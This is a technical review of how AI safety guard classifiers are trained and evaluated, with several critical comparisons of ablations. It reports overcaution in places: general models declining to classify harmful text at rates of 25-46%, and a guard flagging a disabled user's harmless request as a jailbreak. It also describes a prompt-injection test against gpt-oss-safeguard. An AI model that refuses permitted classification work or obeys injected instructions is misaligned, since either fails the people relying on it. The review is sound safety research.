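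A developer who wants DPO to correct a guard's mistakes therefore has to choose the examples carefully. If the guard outputs a reasoning trace $r$ followed by a verdict $v$, the output's log-probability is $\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(v \mid x, r)$. The preferred and rejected outputs can then differ in hundreds of tokens, and making one trace more likely doesn't automatically make a particular other trace less likely. The rejected output can include reasoning that led the guard to the wrong verdict, which SFT on correct examples never includes.

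### Reasoning written for known answers

Liu and colleagues started with four public data sets that had labels but no reasoning.

| Source | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86,759 |
| BeaverTails | 27,186 |
| Aegis | 10,798 |
| ToxicChat | 2,801 |
| Total | 127,544 |

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. It was given each example's prompt, reply and labels, and had to produce small reasoning steps consistent with those labels. It produced 460,659 steps, between three and four per example. Because GPT-4o was given the labels, its text justifies a verdict rather than showing how someone might reach one. Where a label was wrong, GPT-4o presumably justified the wrong verdict, so the traces can pass on labelling errors with a plausible defence of them.

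The team then fine-tuned three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, for three passes over all of this data. The target output contains the reasoning and the same three verdicts that WildGuard gives, and the SFT loss covers all of it. The finished 8-billion-parameter guard writes about 260 tokens per input, compared with 17 for a version that gives only labels, so most of the training signal concerns the wording of the reasoning rather than the verdicts.

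### Finding and weighting hard samples

For the preference stage, the team had the fine-tuned guard answer each training input several times, using random sampling to vary the answers. Inputs that received both right and wrong answers counted as hard samples. For each hard sample, the team randomly picked one right output as preferred and one wrong output as rejected, including the reasoning in both.

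This selection limits preference training to inputs that the guard sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which the DPO loss doesn't do by itself. An input that the guard always gets right produces no pair, so it takes up no training effort. Inputs that it always gets wrong are also excluded, because there is no right output to prefer. Some of those inputs are mislabelled and better left out, but others are the guard's most serious mistakes.

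To find more hard samples, the team trained three more guards, each on the WildGuard data and two of the three smaller datasets. Merging their outputs with the main guard's gave about 23,000 pairs for the smallest model, 14,000 for the middle one and 15,000 for the largest.

Each pair also has a weight $\alpha$ that multiplies its DPO loss:

$$\alpha = 1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{incorr}} - k_{\text{corr}},\, \gamma).$$

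Here $k_{\text{incorr}}$ and $k_{\text{corr}}$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers, and Norm rescales their difference to lie between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.2. The paper doesn't give the exact form of Norm, but suppose the guard answers eight times and Norm divides the difference by eight, then multiplies it by 0.2. With six wrong answers and two right ones, the difference is 4 and the weight is $1 + 0.2 \times 4/8 = 1.1$. With one wrong answer and seven right ones, the difference is −6 and the weight is 0.85. The weights range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest sample counts at most one and a half times as much as the easiest, compared with a factor of 20 in the example with confident verdicts.

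The team also kept the SFT loss during this stage, with a weight of 2, to prevent what they call model collapse. DPO carries this risk because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs. If the log-probability of the preferred output falls by 10 and that of the rejected output falls by 60, the difference grows by 50. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value used for GuardReasoner, the DPO loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.474, even though the preferred output has become about 22,000 times less likely. The SFT loss counteracts this because it rises when good outputs become less likely.

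### What each stage added

The ablation reports F1 averaged over three tasks: harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

| Average F1 | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard data | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Labels only, all four data sets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| SFT with reasoning, all four data sets | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| DPO on the guard's own hard samples | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
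| DPO with hard samples from all the guards | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

The preference stage added between 0.7 and 1.0 points, but the gains were uneven across tasks. In the smallest model, F1 on refusals rose by 3.0 points while F1 on prompts fell by 1.4. The ablation doesn't include a run that continues SFT on the hard samples without DPO, so some of the improvement may come from the SFT loss that the team kept.

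Most of the apparent improvement came earlier, when the team moved from training on labels to training on reasoning. At the largest model size, the reasoning guard scored 4.5 points higher than the guard trained on WildGuard's labels. But the reasoning guard also had about 41,000 more training examples, from three other data sets. In a separate test in which every version learned to reason, leaving out one of those data sets, BeaverTails, cut the largest model's F1 on prompts from 80.35 to 77.83.

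The baseline trained on all four data sets with labels but no reasoning should isolate the effect of reasoning, but its largest model scored only 67.48. Its F1 on refusals was 56.57, compared with 87.65 when the same model was trained on WildGuard's labels alone. More examples shouldn't lower F1 by 31 points, so something probably went wrong with this baseline, perhaps because the four data sets' labels didn't fit together well. The 16-point gap between it and the reasoning guard is therefore poor evidence that reasoning helps.

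### Separating the reasoning from the data

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data, once with the reasoning in the target output and once with the verdicts alone. Na repeated each run three times. After one pass through the data, average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The label-only baseline in the GuardReasoner paper had scored 74.71 at this size, so that baseline was evidently weak.

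Na's results also suggest that the preference stage adds little. A fine-tuning run without DPO reached 81.93, and the released GuardReasoner model scored 82.05 under the same scoring. Repeated runs varied by up to 0.4 points, so the difference is within that variation. An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters that writes no text scored 82.90 with roughly a hundredth of the compute.

Another of Na's findings suggests why. When Na regenerated a reasoning guard's trace, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier could also read the verdict from the guard's internal state near the start of the trace, with almost the same confidence as at the end. The verdict seems to be set before the guard writes its justification, much as it was when GPT-4o wrote justifications for the training data. If so, making one trace more likely than another will change few verdicts. Na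 suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores.

At 8 billion parameters, reasoning seems to help slightly. In the Nvidia study *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained the same Llama model in several ways on WildGuard's data. DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning, again with access to the labels. The custom policies in the table are rules that can differ from WildGuard's, such as a ban on tax advice.

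| Average F1 | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning, about 300 tokens | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One-sentence reasoning, about 15 tokens | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained in both modes, answering without reasoning | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained in both modes, answering with reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Full reasoning, then more SFT on difficult samples | 84.8 | 87.5 |

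With the data held constant, reasoning added 0.9 points on the safety benchmarks, far less than the 4.5 points in the GuardReasoner ablation. One sentence of reasoning worked as well as a long trace. The guard trained in both modes, with reasoning in half of its examples, did just as well on these benchmarks when it skipped the reasoning at inference. At least with a fixed taxonomy, the benefit seems to come more from training on the traces than from generating them. On custom policies, however, the guard that reasoned at full length had a clear lead.

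Sreedhar and colleagues (last row of the table) continued SFT on samples near the guard's decision boundary, which raised F1 on the safety benchmarks by 0.7 points. GuardReasoner's largest model gained the same amount from DPO on its hard samples. The tests and data differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but they fit the derivation for one-token verdicts, in which the choice of examples matters more than the choice of loss.

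### The cost of reasoning, and models that decline to judge

On one GPU, the largest GuardReasoner took 36 milliseconds per input and the label-only version took 14. A model of this size cannot generate 260 tokens for a single user in 36 milliseconds, so the figure must be an average over many inputs processed together, and an individual user would wait much longer.

Training took 25.2 GPU hours for SFT and 5.3 for DPO, against 21.3 for the label-only version. These figures can't include the three extra guards that helped to find hard samples. Those guards were trained on between 79% and 98% of the data, so if training time grows with the amount of data, they took about 68 GPU hours together. That is little compute for a company training one guard, but it is more than twice the 30.5 GPU hours for the rest of the training, and the hard samples added only about 0.45 points at every model size.

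Liu and colleagues also tested general-purpose models as guards and found that they often declined to classify the text, apparently because it contained harmful content. GPT-4 declined 24.8% of the time, GPT-4o 36.8%, o1-preview 39.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 42.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45.9%. The team counted each of these cases as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". Declining therefore raises a model's score when the text is harmful and lowers it when the text is harmless, so the scores partly measure how readily a model declines. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A guard fine-tuned for the task avoids the problem because its training data contain only verdicts.

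GuardReasoner's largest model scored an average of 84.09 in the main comparison, while GPT-4o, prompted to reason, scored 78.62. The model could outperform GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o generated its training data, because GPT-4o had the correct labels when generating that data but not during the evaluation.

The paper also reports an average of 90.98 after correcting labels in the tests. Three annotators reviewed the cases GuardReasoner had got wrong, saw its verdict and explanation, and decided whether to change the original label. This may well have fixed real errors, but nobody reviewed the cases in which GuardReasoner agreed with a wrong label, and its explanations could have swayed the annotators. On prompts, the corrections raised GuardReasoner's F1 by 8.8 points and Llama Guard 3's by 0.9, as one would expect when only GuardReasoner's mistakes were reviewed. The uncorrected average of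 84.09 is therefore the figure to use when comparing GuardReasoner with other guards.

### From DPO to reinforcement learning

An overlapping team soon replaced DPO with GRPO. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) extended the guard to images in *GuardReasoner-VL*, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. After SFT on 123,000 examples with reasoning, they ran the guard four times on each example and kept those it got wrong every time. The earlier DPO stage had to discard such examples. GRPO can use them because it samples new answers during training, here 16 per input. If the guard has a 10% chance of getting an input right, it will fail all four times about 66% of the time, but at least one of 16 new attempts will be right about 81% of the time. One right answer is enough to give the group unequal rewards. However, examples with a wrong label also tend to pass this filter.

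A fifth of the reinforcement learning data came from joining two examples and labelling the result harmful if either part was. This trains the guard to look for harmful content inside mostly harmless content. The reward was zero for a fully correct answer and negative otherwise. Wrong answers with longer reasoning received a smaller penalty, to encourage the guard to reason at greater length about cases it couldn't solve. A version that stopped rewarding length much earlier produced 12% to 14% fewer tokens and lost 0.4 to 1.1 points of F1.

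Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, added video and audio and turned the treatment of length around. They returned to hard samples with both right and wrong answers. An output earns half a point for each correct verdict, on the prompt and on the reply, and if both are correct it loses a little for exceeding a target length:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \beta\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\, L - L_{\text{target}})}{L_{\text{target}}}\right).$$

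Here $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the score for the verdicts, $L$ is the length in tokens and $\beta$ is now the largest possible penalty. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of zero. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and the guard gives four correct answers, two at the target length and two at twice that length. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.85 and 0.85. The short answers therefore get an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, whereas a reward for accuracy alone would give all four an advantage of zero.

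| | F1, prompts | F1, replies | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT only | 85.34 | 71.46 | 278 |
| 3B, GRPO for accuracy | 86.19 | 71.43 | 281 |
| 3B, GRPO for accuracy and brevity | 86.20 | 72.77 | 177 |
| 7B, SFT only | 85.35 | 71.81 | 280 |
| 7B, GRPO for accuracy | 86.05 | 73.05 | 280 |
| 7B, GRPO for accuracy and brevity | 86.39 | 72.85 | 177 |

Reinforcement learning again added about one point of F1. More usefully, it shortened the output by more than a third with no loss of accuracy. Plain SFT on traces from GPT-4o or another teacher can't easily teach this, because length is a property of the whole output and the labels give no target for it.

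The same paper compares the original GuardReasoner with newer guards on text. The largest GuardReasoner model scored 80.8 on prompts and 77.3 on replies. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, trained with SFT alone, scored 84.2 on prompts and 76.3 on replies in loose mode, and 76.8 and 78.8 in strict mode. Reasoning and a preference stage haven't given GuardReasoner a lasting lead over a guard trained on more than nine times as many examples.

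### Preference training on 400 queries

*Refining Input Guardrails* (Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference optimisation helps when there is very little data. The researchers trained four general-purpose models to explain whether a query was malicious or a jailbreak and then give a verdict. The training set had 400 queries, half of them harmless. Each query had one good answer, which the researchers had corrected by hand, and three bad ones. The bad answers included faulty reasoning with a wrong verdict, subtly flawed reasoning with either verdict, and rambling text without the required fields.

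After SFT with LoRA, the team tried two kinds of preference optimisation, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from single outputs marked as good or bad rather than from pairs. On about 6,800 test queries, SFT produced by far the largest improvement in all four models. DPO and KTO each added a little more, and KTO did slightly better than DPO on every model except Llama 3.

The best guard, Llama 3 with DPO, caught 93.3% of attacks and flagged 0.8% of harmless queries, for an F1 of 96.1. Llama Guard 2 caught 54.2% of attacks on the same test, for an F1 of 69.2. Another language model had written the harmless queries as ordinary requests, clearly different from attacks, which made them easy to classify.

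Training also made the output format more reliable, which matters as much as accuracy when a service uses a program to extract the verdict. Before this training, Llama 3 answered in the wrong format 16.8% of the time, sometimes because it replied to the query instead of judging it. After SFT and DPO, the rate fell to 0.3%, though every kind of training, including SFT alone, reduced it sharply.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues suspect that the preference stage added little because it needs more rejected answers, or more varied ones. Another possible reason is that most of the rejected answers were written deliberately, with another model's help. The guard may rarely have produced anything like them after SFT, so making them less likely would change little. GuardReasoner's pairs came from guards trained for the same task, so they contained mistakes that such guards make.

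These guards could still reach absurd verdicts even with reasoning. One user with Parkinson's disease asked for a workaround because typing account details was difficult. The untrained model didn't flag the request, but the KTO version of Llama 3 flagged it as a jailbreak. Its reasoning was that the user might be asking to bypass security measures.

### GuardTrace-VL and disagreement between judges

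GuardTrace-VL checks a question, any accompanying images, a model's written reasoning and its final answer together. In one example, a model's reasoning explains how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box, but its answer recommends calling a professional, so a guard that reads only the answer would judge the response safe.

*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between three language models to assign examples to training stages. Each model wrote an analysis and labelled each exchange safe, potentially harmful or harmful.

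1. When all three agreed, the example went into SFT. There were 4,625 of these.
2. When two agreed, the example became a DPO pair, with an analysis from the majority as preferred and the dissenting one as rejected. There were 4,950 of these.
3. When all three disagreed, human experts chose a right and a wrong analysis. These 287 pairs went into a second round of DPO, together with 726 pairs on which the guard still made mistakes after the first round. A stronger model had confirmed that the guard, and not the label, was wrong.

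The disagreements thus became training data, whereas most pipelines would settle them by majority vote and discard them. The starting point was a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters. These are its F1 scores on the two parts of the test that resemble the training data and the two that don't, with an average weighted by the number of examples in each part.

| F1 | S-Eval-VL | HADES-Eval | MM-Eval | MMJ-Eval | Average |
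|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.6 | 34.3 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| SFT | 89.9 | 94.1 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| First round of DPO | 92.2 | 94.8 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| Second round of DPO | 93.3 | 95.9 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The two rounds of DPO added 2.4 points. But the first round also doubled the number of training examples, and the new ones were harder. Xiang and colleagues don't report training a guard on the same 4,950 examples by SFT on the majority's analysis, so the extra data may account for much of the gain. DPO added less in GuardReasoner, where every hard sample came from the data already used for SFT.

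*ReasoningShield* (2025) provides a rough check on how much the training data matter when the training stages stay the same. This guard also judges other models' reasoning traces. Its smallest version started from the same 1-billion-parameter model as the smallest GuardReasoner and went through the same sequence of SFT and DPO. On a test made of reasoning traces, it scored 87.5, compared with 78.7 for the GuardReasoner of the same size. ReasoningShield had trained on questions from two of the test's four sources, but it also led by more than six points on the other two.

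## gpt-oss-safeguard and reasoning from a written policy

GuardReasoner explains its verdicts, but it learned what counts as harmful from its training labels, so a service with different rules can't simply give it those rules. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) listed categories in the prompt and asked GuardReasoner which one a text violated. Its answers stayed in its own output format and never named the right category. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy as part of its input and reasons from it.

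### Inferring a policy or reading it

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the new model with traditional classifiers, such as those behind the company's moderation service. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, without the policy behind the labels as input. It can only approximate that policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

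A traditional classifier estimates $p_\theta(v \mid x)$, the probability of verdict $v$ for text $x$, and stores whatever it has learned of the policy in its weights $\theta$. A guard that takes the policy as input estimates $p_\theta(v \mid s, x)$, where $s$ is the policy's text. The written policy helps when the training labels fit more than one rule. If every scam in the training data mentions cryptocurrency, "flag scams" and "flag cryptocurrency" fit the labels equally well, but the policy can specify which rule is intended.

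Some earlier guards also take part of their policy as input at run time. Llama Guard takes a list of categories and Shieldstral takes a single yes/no question, but both output a verdict without first reasoning through the rules.

OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard where a harm is new or changing, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, labelled examples are scarce, or an explanation matters more than speed. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use it to find fake reviews, neither of which appears in the usual harm taxonomies.

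### Inputs, reasoning levels and outputs

The guard comes in two sizes, fine-tuned from gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the original models as text-only reasoning models with open weights. The larger guard has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token and fits on one H100 GPU, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

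According to the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and the open safety tools group ROOST, the developer puts the policy in the system message and the content to judge in the user message. The developer can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium (the default) or high. The guard outputs its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another. The policy specifies the verdict's format, which can be a 0 or 1, a category code, or a short record with the violated rules and a one-sentence reason.

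The record can also contain a confidence level such as "high", but this is a word the model writes, not a probability that a service can compare with a threshold. A service would normally make the guard stricter by editing the policy.

ROOST and OpenAI advise writing policies with instructions, definitions, criteria, and examples of content that does and doesn't violate the policy. They suggest avoiding words like "usually" and stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens worked best. Putting several policies in one prompt makes the model somewhat less accurate.

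### One message under two policies

The guide includes a spam policy and a policy on activities that are dangerous for teenagers. Applying each as written gives a different verdict on a post such as "You can do your own ear piercing. Ice the lobe first, then push a hollow needle through."

| | Dangerous activities | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy forbids | Help with piercings and similar procedures at home | Unsolicited, repetitive or deceptive promotion |
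| What the message does | Explains how to pierce an ear | Gives advice and sells nothing |
| Verdict | Violation, category DC3 | No violation, category SP0 |

If the writer adds an advertisement for needles from their own shop, the message violates both policies. If the service decides to allow advice on ear piercing, it can add an exception to the first policy without retraining the model. The original message then violates neither policy.

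### What OpenAI discloses about the training

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It began training the internal tool with reinforcement learning on policy labelling tasks, rewarding the model for matching the correct judgements of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgement.

It's less clear how OpenAI trained the open models. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that they received further training to reason from a supplied policy, with no extra biological or cybersecurity data. OpenAI also trained them on examples of conflicting messages, so that they would follow system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages. It does not give the number of examples, the policies in them, the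 reward formula or the division between SFT and reinforcement learning. It seems likely that the open models had the same reinforcement learning as Safety Reasoner, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

OpenAI says it did not directly optimise the model's written reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make that reasoning less informative about how the model reaches its verdict. The drawback is that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the supplied policy.

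OpenAI advises against using the guard as a chatbot because the company trained it to classify content, and the original gpt-oss models are better for conversation. OpenAI still tested the guards as chatbots, since anyone can download them. On a set of difficult conversations, the smaller guard gave acceptable replies to 65.7% of requests about violent crime, compared with 74.4% for its starting model. The guard did better in some other categories.

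In another of these tests, a user message tried to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The smaller guard resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for its starting model. OpenAI considers this less important for a guard because ordinary users shouldn't be talking to it. The result is still relevant to classification, because the text a guard judges also arrives in the user message and an attacker can put instructions in it. The test used chat rather than classification, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would change a verdict.

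### Accuracy with several policies

For its main test, OpenAI put several policies in the prompt at once. An answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The table also gives F1 on two public sets, both using OpenAI's own policy wording.

| | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
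| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The 46.3% accuracy understates how well the model applies each individual policy. With five policies and independent errors, it would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, since $0.857^5 \approx 0.463$. The starting model's 32.5% would correspond to about 80%. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies.

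Further training raised the two guards' multi-policy accuracy by 11.5 and 13.8 points over their starting models, and their F1 on the public sets by 2.5 to 4.2 points. The multi-policy gains are larger, but they were measured on a private test that OpenAI labelled itself, perhaps in the same way as the training data. The larger guard did no better than the smaller one on the public sets, so its extra size seems to help mainly when there are several policies to apply.

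OpenAI names two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth training for complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI therefore runs small, high-recall classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner, which sometimes checks it in the background while the user continues. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches. Anthropic's probe-based guard, which covers far fewer kinds of harm, adds roughly 1%.

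Long policies were also hard for the models in outside tests. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that read their policy, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when they judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, than when they had to find every violated rule in a full policy. Of the five guards tested, only these two could return a list of violated rules.

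*SafePro* (2026) tested guard models on unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. Given a policy written for this task, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beat Qwen3Guard by a wide margin, but general-purpose models prompted as judges did better still. This suggests that a suitable policy doesn't make up for a lack of professional knowledge.

### GSPR and its rewards

GSPR is an open example of how to train such a guard. Li and colleagues built two versions, one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one from Qwen3-8B. They took about 49,000 examples from six public collections, including Aegis and WildGuard's data, which together have 19 taxonomies and 167 categories. More than half of the categories came from rules for schools and for the human resources departments of technology companies.

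Each GSPR training prompt lists a random selection of categories from the example's taxonomy, always including the one the text violates. The guard writes its reasoning, a verdict and the most relevant category. Llama Guard's training sometimes left out the violated category. Because GSPR's never does, a model could learn to give the verdict without using the list, and would need the list only to name the category.

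Training begins with a small round of SFT, often called a cold start. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the correct labels for 80 examples from each taxonomy and wrote explanations that went through the categories one by one. After filtering, 1,383 remained. GRPO follows, with five sampled outputs per prompt and the reward

$$R = R_f\,(0.55\,R_s + 0.45\,R_c).$$

The safety reward $R_s$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The category reward $R_c$ scores the category the same way, and the right category for safe text is "not applicable". The format reward $R_f$ is 0 if the output has the wrong layout, mixes languages or repeats itself too much. Otherwise it is 0.5 if the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as the reasoning, and 1 if it is shorter. Li and colleagues added the 0.5 level because the model had begun to produce rambling text after its reasoning.

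Suppose the guard produces these five outputs for one unsafe text. GSPR calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, here 0.41, from its reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict and category | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Right verdict, wrong category | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Right verdict and category, then rambling | 0.50 | 0.09 |
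| Wrong verdict and category | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Right verdict and category, in mixed languages | 0.00 | −0.41 |

Because $R_f$ multiplies the other terms, a correct answer in an unusable format gets zero reward. If the reward had depended only on the verdict, the outputs with the right and wrong categories would have scored the same.

### What GSPR's ablations show

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts and categories for the version built on Qwen2.5. The familiar tests use taxonomies from the training data, and the new ones don't.

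| | Verdict, familiar | Category, familiar | Verdict, new | Category, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 42.0 | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| SFT on 1,383 examples | 81.9 | 68.4 | 90.2 | 72.6 |
| GRPO alone, no category reward | 85.5 | 67.3 | 92.8 | 74.1 |
| GRPO alone, all rewards | 82.3 | 54.1 | 91.0 | 56.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO with all rewards | 85.7 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 79.7 |

The small SFT stage accounts for most of the improvement in naming categories. Without it, the full reward did worse than a simpler one that ignored the category. With Qwen3 as the starting model, though, the category reward helped even without SFT. Qwen3 also had less to gain. On new taxonomies, the full training raised its verdict accuracy from 92.7% to 93.1% and its category accuracy from 76.5% to 79.9%.

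A further experiment kept the SFT stage and varied the weights of the two rewards. The guard named the right category 72.4% of the time when the category reward had no weight, and about 78% of the time when its weight was 0.2 or more. Verdict accuracy stayed between 86% and 87%, so the category reward improved category accuracy but had little effect on verdicts.

The paper also compares SFT, GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, and concludes that reinforcement learning is necessary. The comparison is uneven because the SFT and PPO versions had no cold start, while the scores listed for GRPO are identical to those of the version that had one. Without a cold start, GRPO named the right category on new taxonomies 56.1% of the time, which is worse than SFT's 62.2%. PPO reached 76.4%, which is better evidence that reinforcement learning can help.

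GRPO made the reasoning much shorter. The Qwen2.5 version averaged 291 words per answer after SFT and 34 after GRPO. Although 34 words is too few to discuss each category in turn, as the SFT examples had done, the guard became more accurate. With Qwen3, the cold start also stopped the model from switching between English and Chinese, which it did in 15.6% of answers when trained with GRPO alone.

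Two students examined 80 of the guard's wrong answers. It misread the policy in 20 of them, flagged permitted content in 17, and in 10 gave a final verdict that contradicted its reasoning. The reasoning will sometimes mislead a developer who reads it to find the cause of a mistake.

On the new taxonomies, GSPR was right 92.8% of the time and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 89.0%. The policy wording may explain some of this gap. On OpenAI's moderation set, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 76.6 with Li and colleagues' category list and 82.9 in OpenAI's test with OpenAI's own policies. The two tests may have differed in other settings, but results for guards of this kind depend partly on the policies developers write for them.

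### AdaGuard and counterfactual examples

GSPR varies the list of categories, but AdaGuard's data also vary what the rules allow. AdaGuard judges the recorded actions of AI agents, and Feng and colleagues altered their examples in three ways:

- Policy counterfactuals keep the interaction fixed and change a permission, condition, threshold or exception.
- Behavioural counterfactuals keep the policy fixed and change what happened, such as whether the user had authorised an action or whether the agent refused.
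- Structural changes reorder the rules, rename them or add rules that the agent didn't break. The correct answer keeps its meaning.

Suppose, for example, that an agent tries to send a confidential file and the tool returns an error. This violates a rule against attempting to send such files, but not a rule against sending them. If the tool had succeeded, the agent would have broken both rules. A guard that simply associates confidential files with harm can't get all of these cases right.

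The three AdaGuard models started from Qwen3Guard, so they were already guards with a fixed taxonomy. In SFT, the tokens of the verdict had four times the weight of the tokens of the explanation. The reinforcement learning stage, called SafePO, samples eight responses per input and compares the predicted list of broken rules, $P$, with the correct list, $G$:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is invalid} \\ 1 & \text{if } P = G \\ 0.8 + 0.15\,F_{\text{seq}} & \text{if the rules are right but in the wrong order} \\ -0.5 + F_{\text{set}} + 0.25\,F_{\text{seq}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

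$F_{\text{set}}$ is the F1 between the two sets of rules, and $F_{\text{seq}}$ is a similar score that takes order into account. If the agent broke rules 2 and 7, listing only rule 2 gives 0.67 for both scores and a reward of 0.33. Listing rules 2, 7 and 9 gives 0.8 for both and a reward of 0.5. Reporting no violation gives a reward of −0.5. A plain right-or-wrong reward would treat these three answers alike. SafePO also subtracts up to 0.05 from the reward for long answers that aren't exactly right.

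SafePO gives the verdict two thirds of the weight in each update, however long the explanation is. If every token had equal weight, a 10-token verdict with a 200-token explanation would get about 5%. A separate value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far, adjusts the weights within the explanation and within the verdict.

| Accuracy | AdaGuard's test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
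| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| AdaGuard 8B after SFT | 88.4% | 74.8% |
| AdaGuard 8B after SafePO | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaGuard 4B after SFT | 89.9% | 72.6% |
| AdaGuard 4B after SafePO | 89.3% | 71.8% |

On DynaBench, an outside test with different user-defined rules, Qwen3Guard caught only about 2% of violations because it kept applying its own taxonomy. SFT accounts for nearly all of AdaGuard's improvement. At the largest model size, SafePO added about 11 correct answers on each test, out of 1,000 and 543, and at 4 billion parameters accuracy fell slightly. Feng and colleagues also ran the SFT models with a different version of their evaluation code, and each result comes from a single run.

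They report no controlled ablations of SafePO's components. They also didn't train a version without the counterfactuals, so the paper doesn't show how much those examples contributed. This skill can transfer poorly to other tests. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard from DynaBench's developers, scored 80.1% on DynaBench but 64.1% on AdaGuard's test.

### Nvidia's study of data, length and custom policies

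Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia found that reasoning helped more on custom policies than on standard benchmarks. They also trained reasoning guards on random subsets of different sizes from WildGuard's data.

| Training examples | Passes through the data | Average F1, safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 74.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 78.0 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 82.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 84.0 |
| All | 5 | 84.1 |
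| 500 | 50 | 82.8 |

Training on 5,000 examples worked as well as training on the full set. In the last row, 50 passes through 500 examples scored only about a point lower than five passes through 5,000, which is the same amount of training. Much of the apparent benefit of more data in the upper rows therefore comes from longer training. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need less data than guards that output only labels, but they trained only reasoning guards on these subsets, so the comparison is incomplete.

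Reasoning improved accuracy on custom policies almost entirely on one of two benchmarks, CoSA, whose policies can contradict ordinary safety rules. One CoSA policy, for a game studio, permits violent language. Reasoning raised F1 on CoSA from 81.8 to 88.2, though with a single sentence of reasoning, it reached only 83.7. On DynaGuardrail, whose policies overlap more with the training taxonomy, the score rose only from 87.1 to 87.6. Adding the 1,080 topic-following dialogues used for Aegis 2.0 raised the CoSA score of the guard trained on 5,000 examples from 86.2 to 90.9.

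Full reasoning made the guard take 2.7 times as long per input, and one-sentence reasoning made it take 1.35 times as long. Full reasoning might be worth the wait for a service with unusual rules, but the benefit also depends on the model. When the team repeated the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reasoning raised the average on custom policies only from 83.1 to 83.4.

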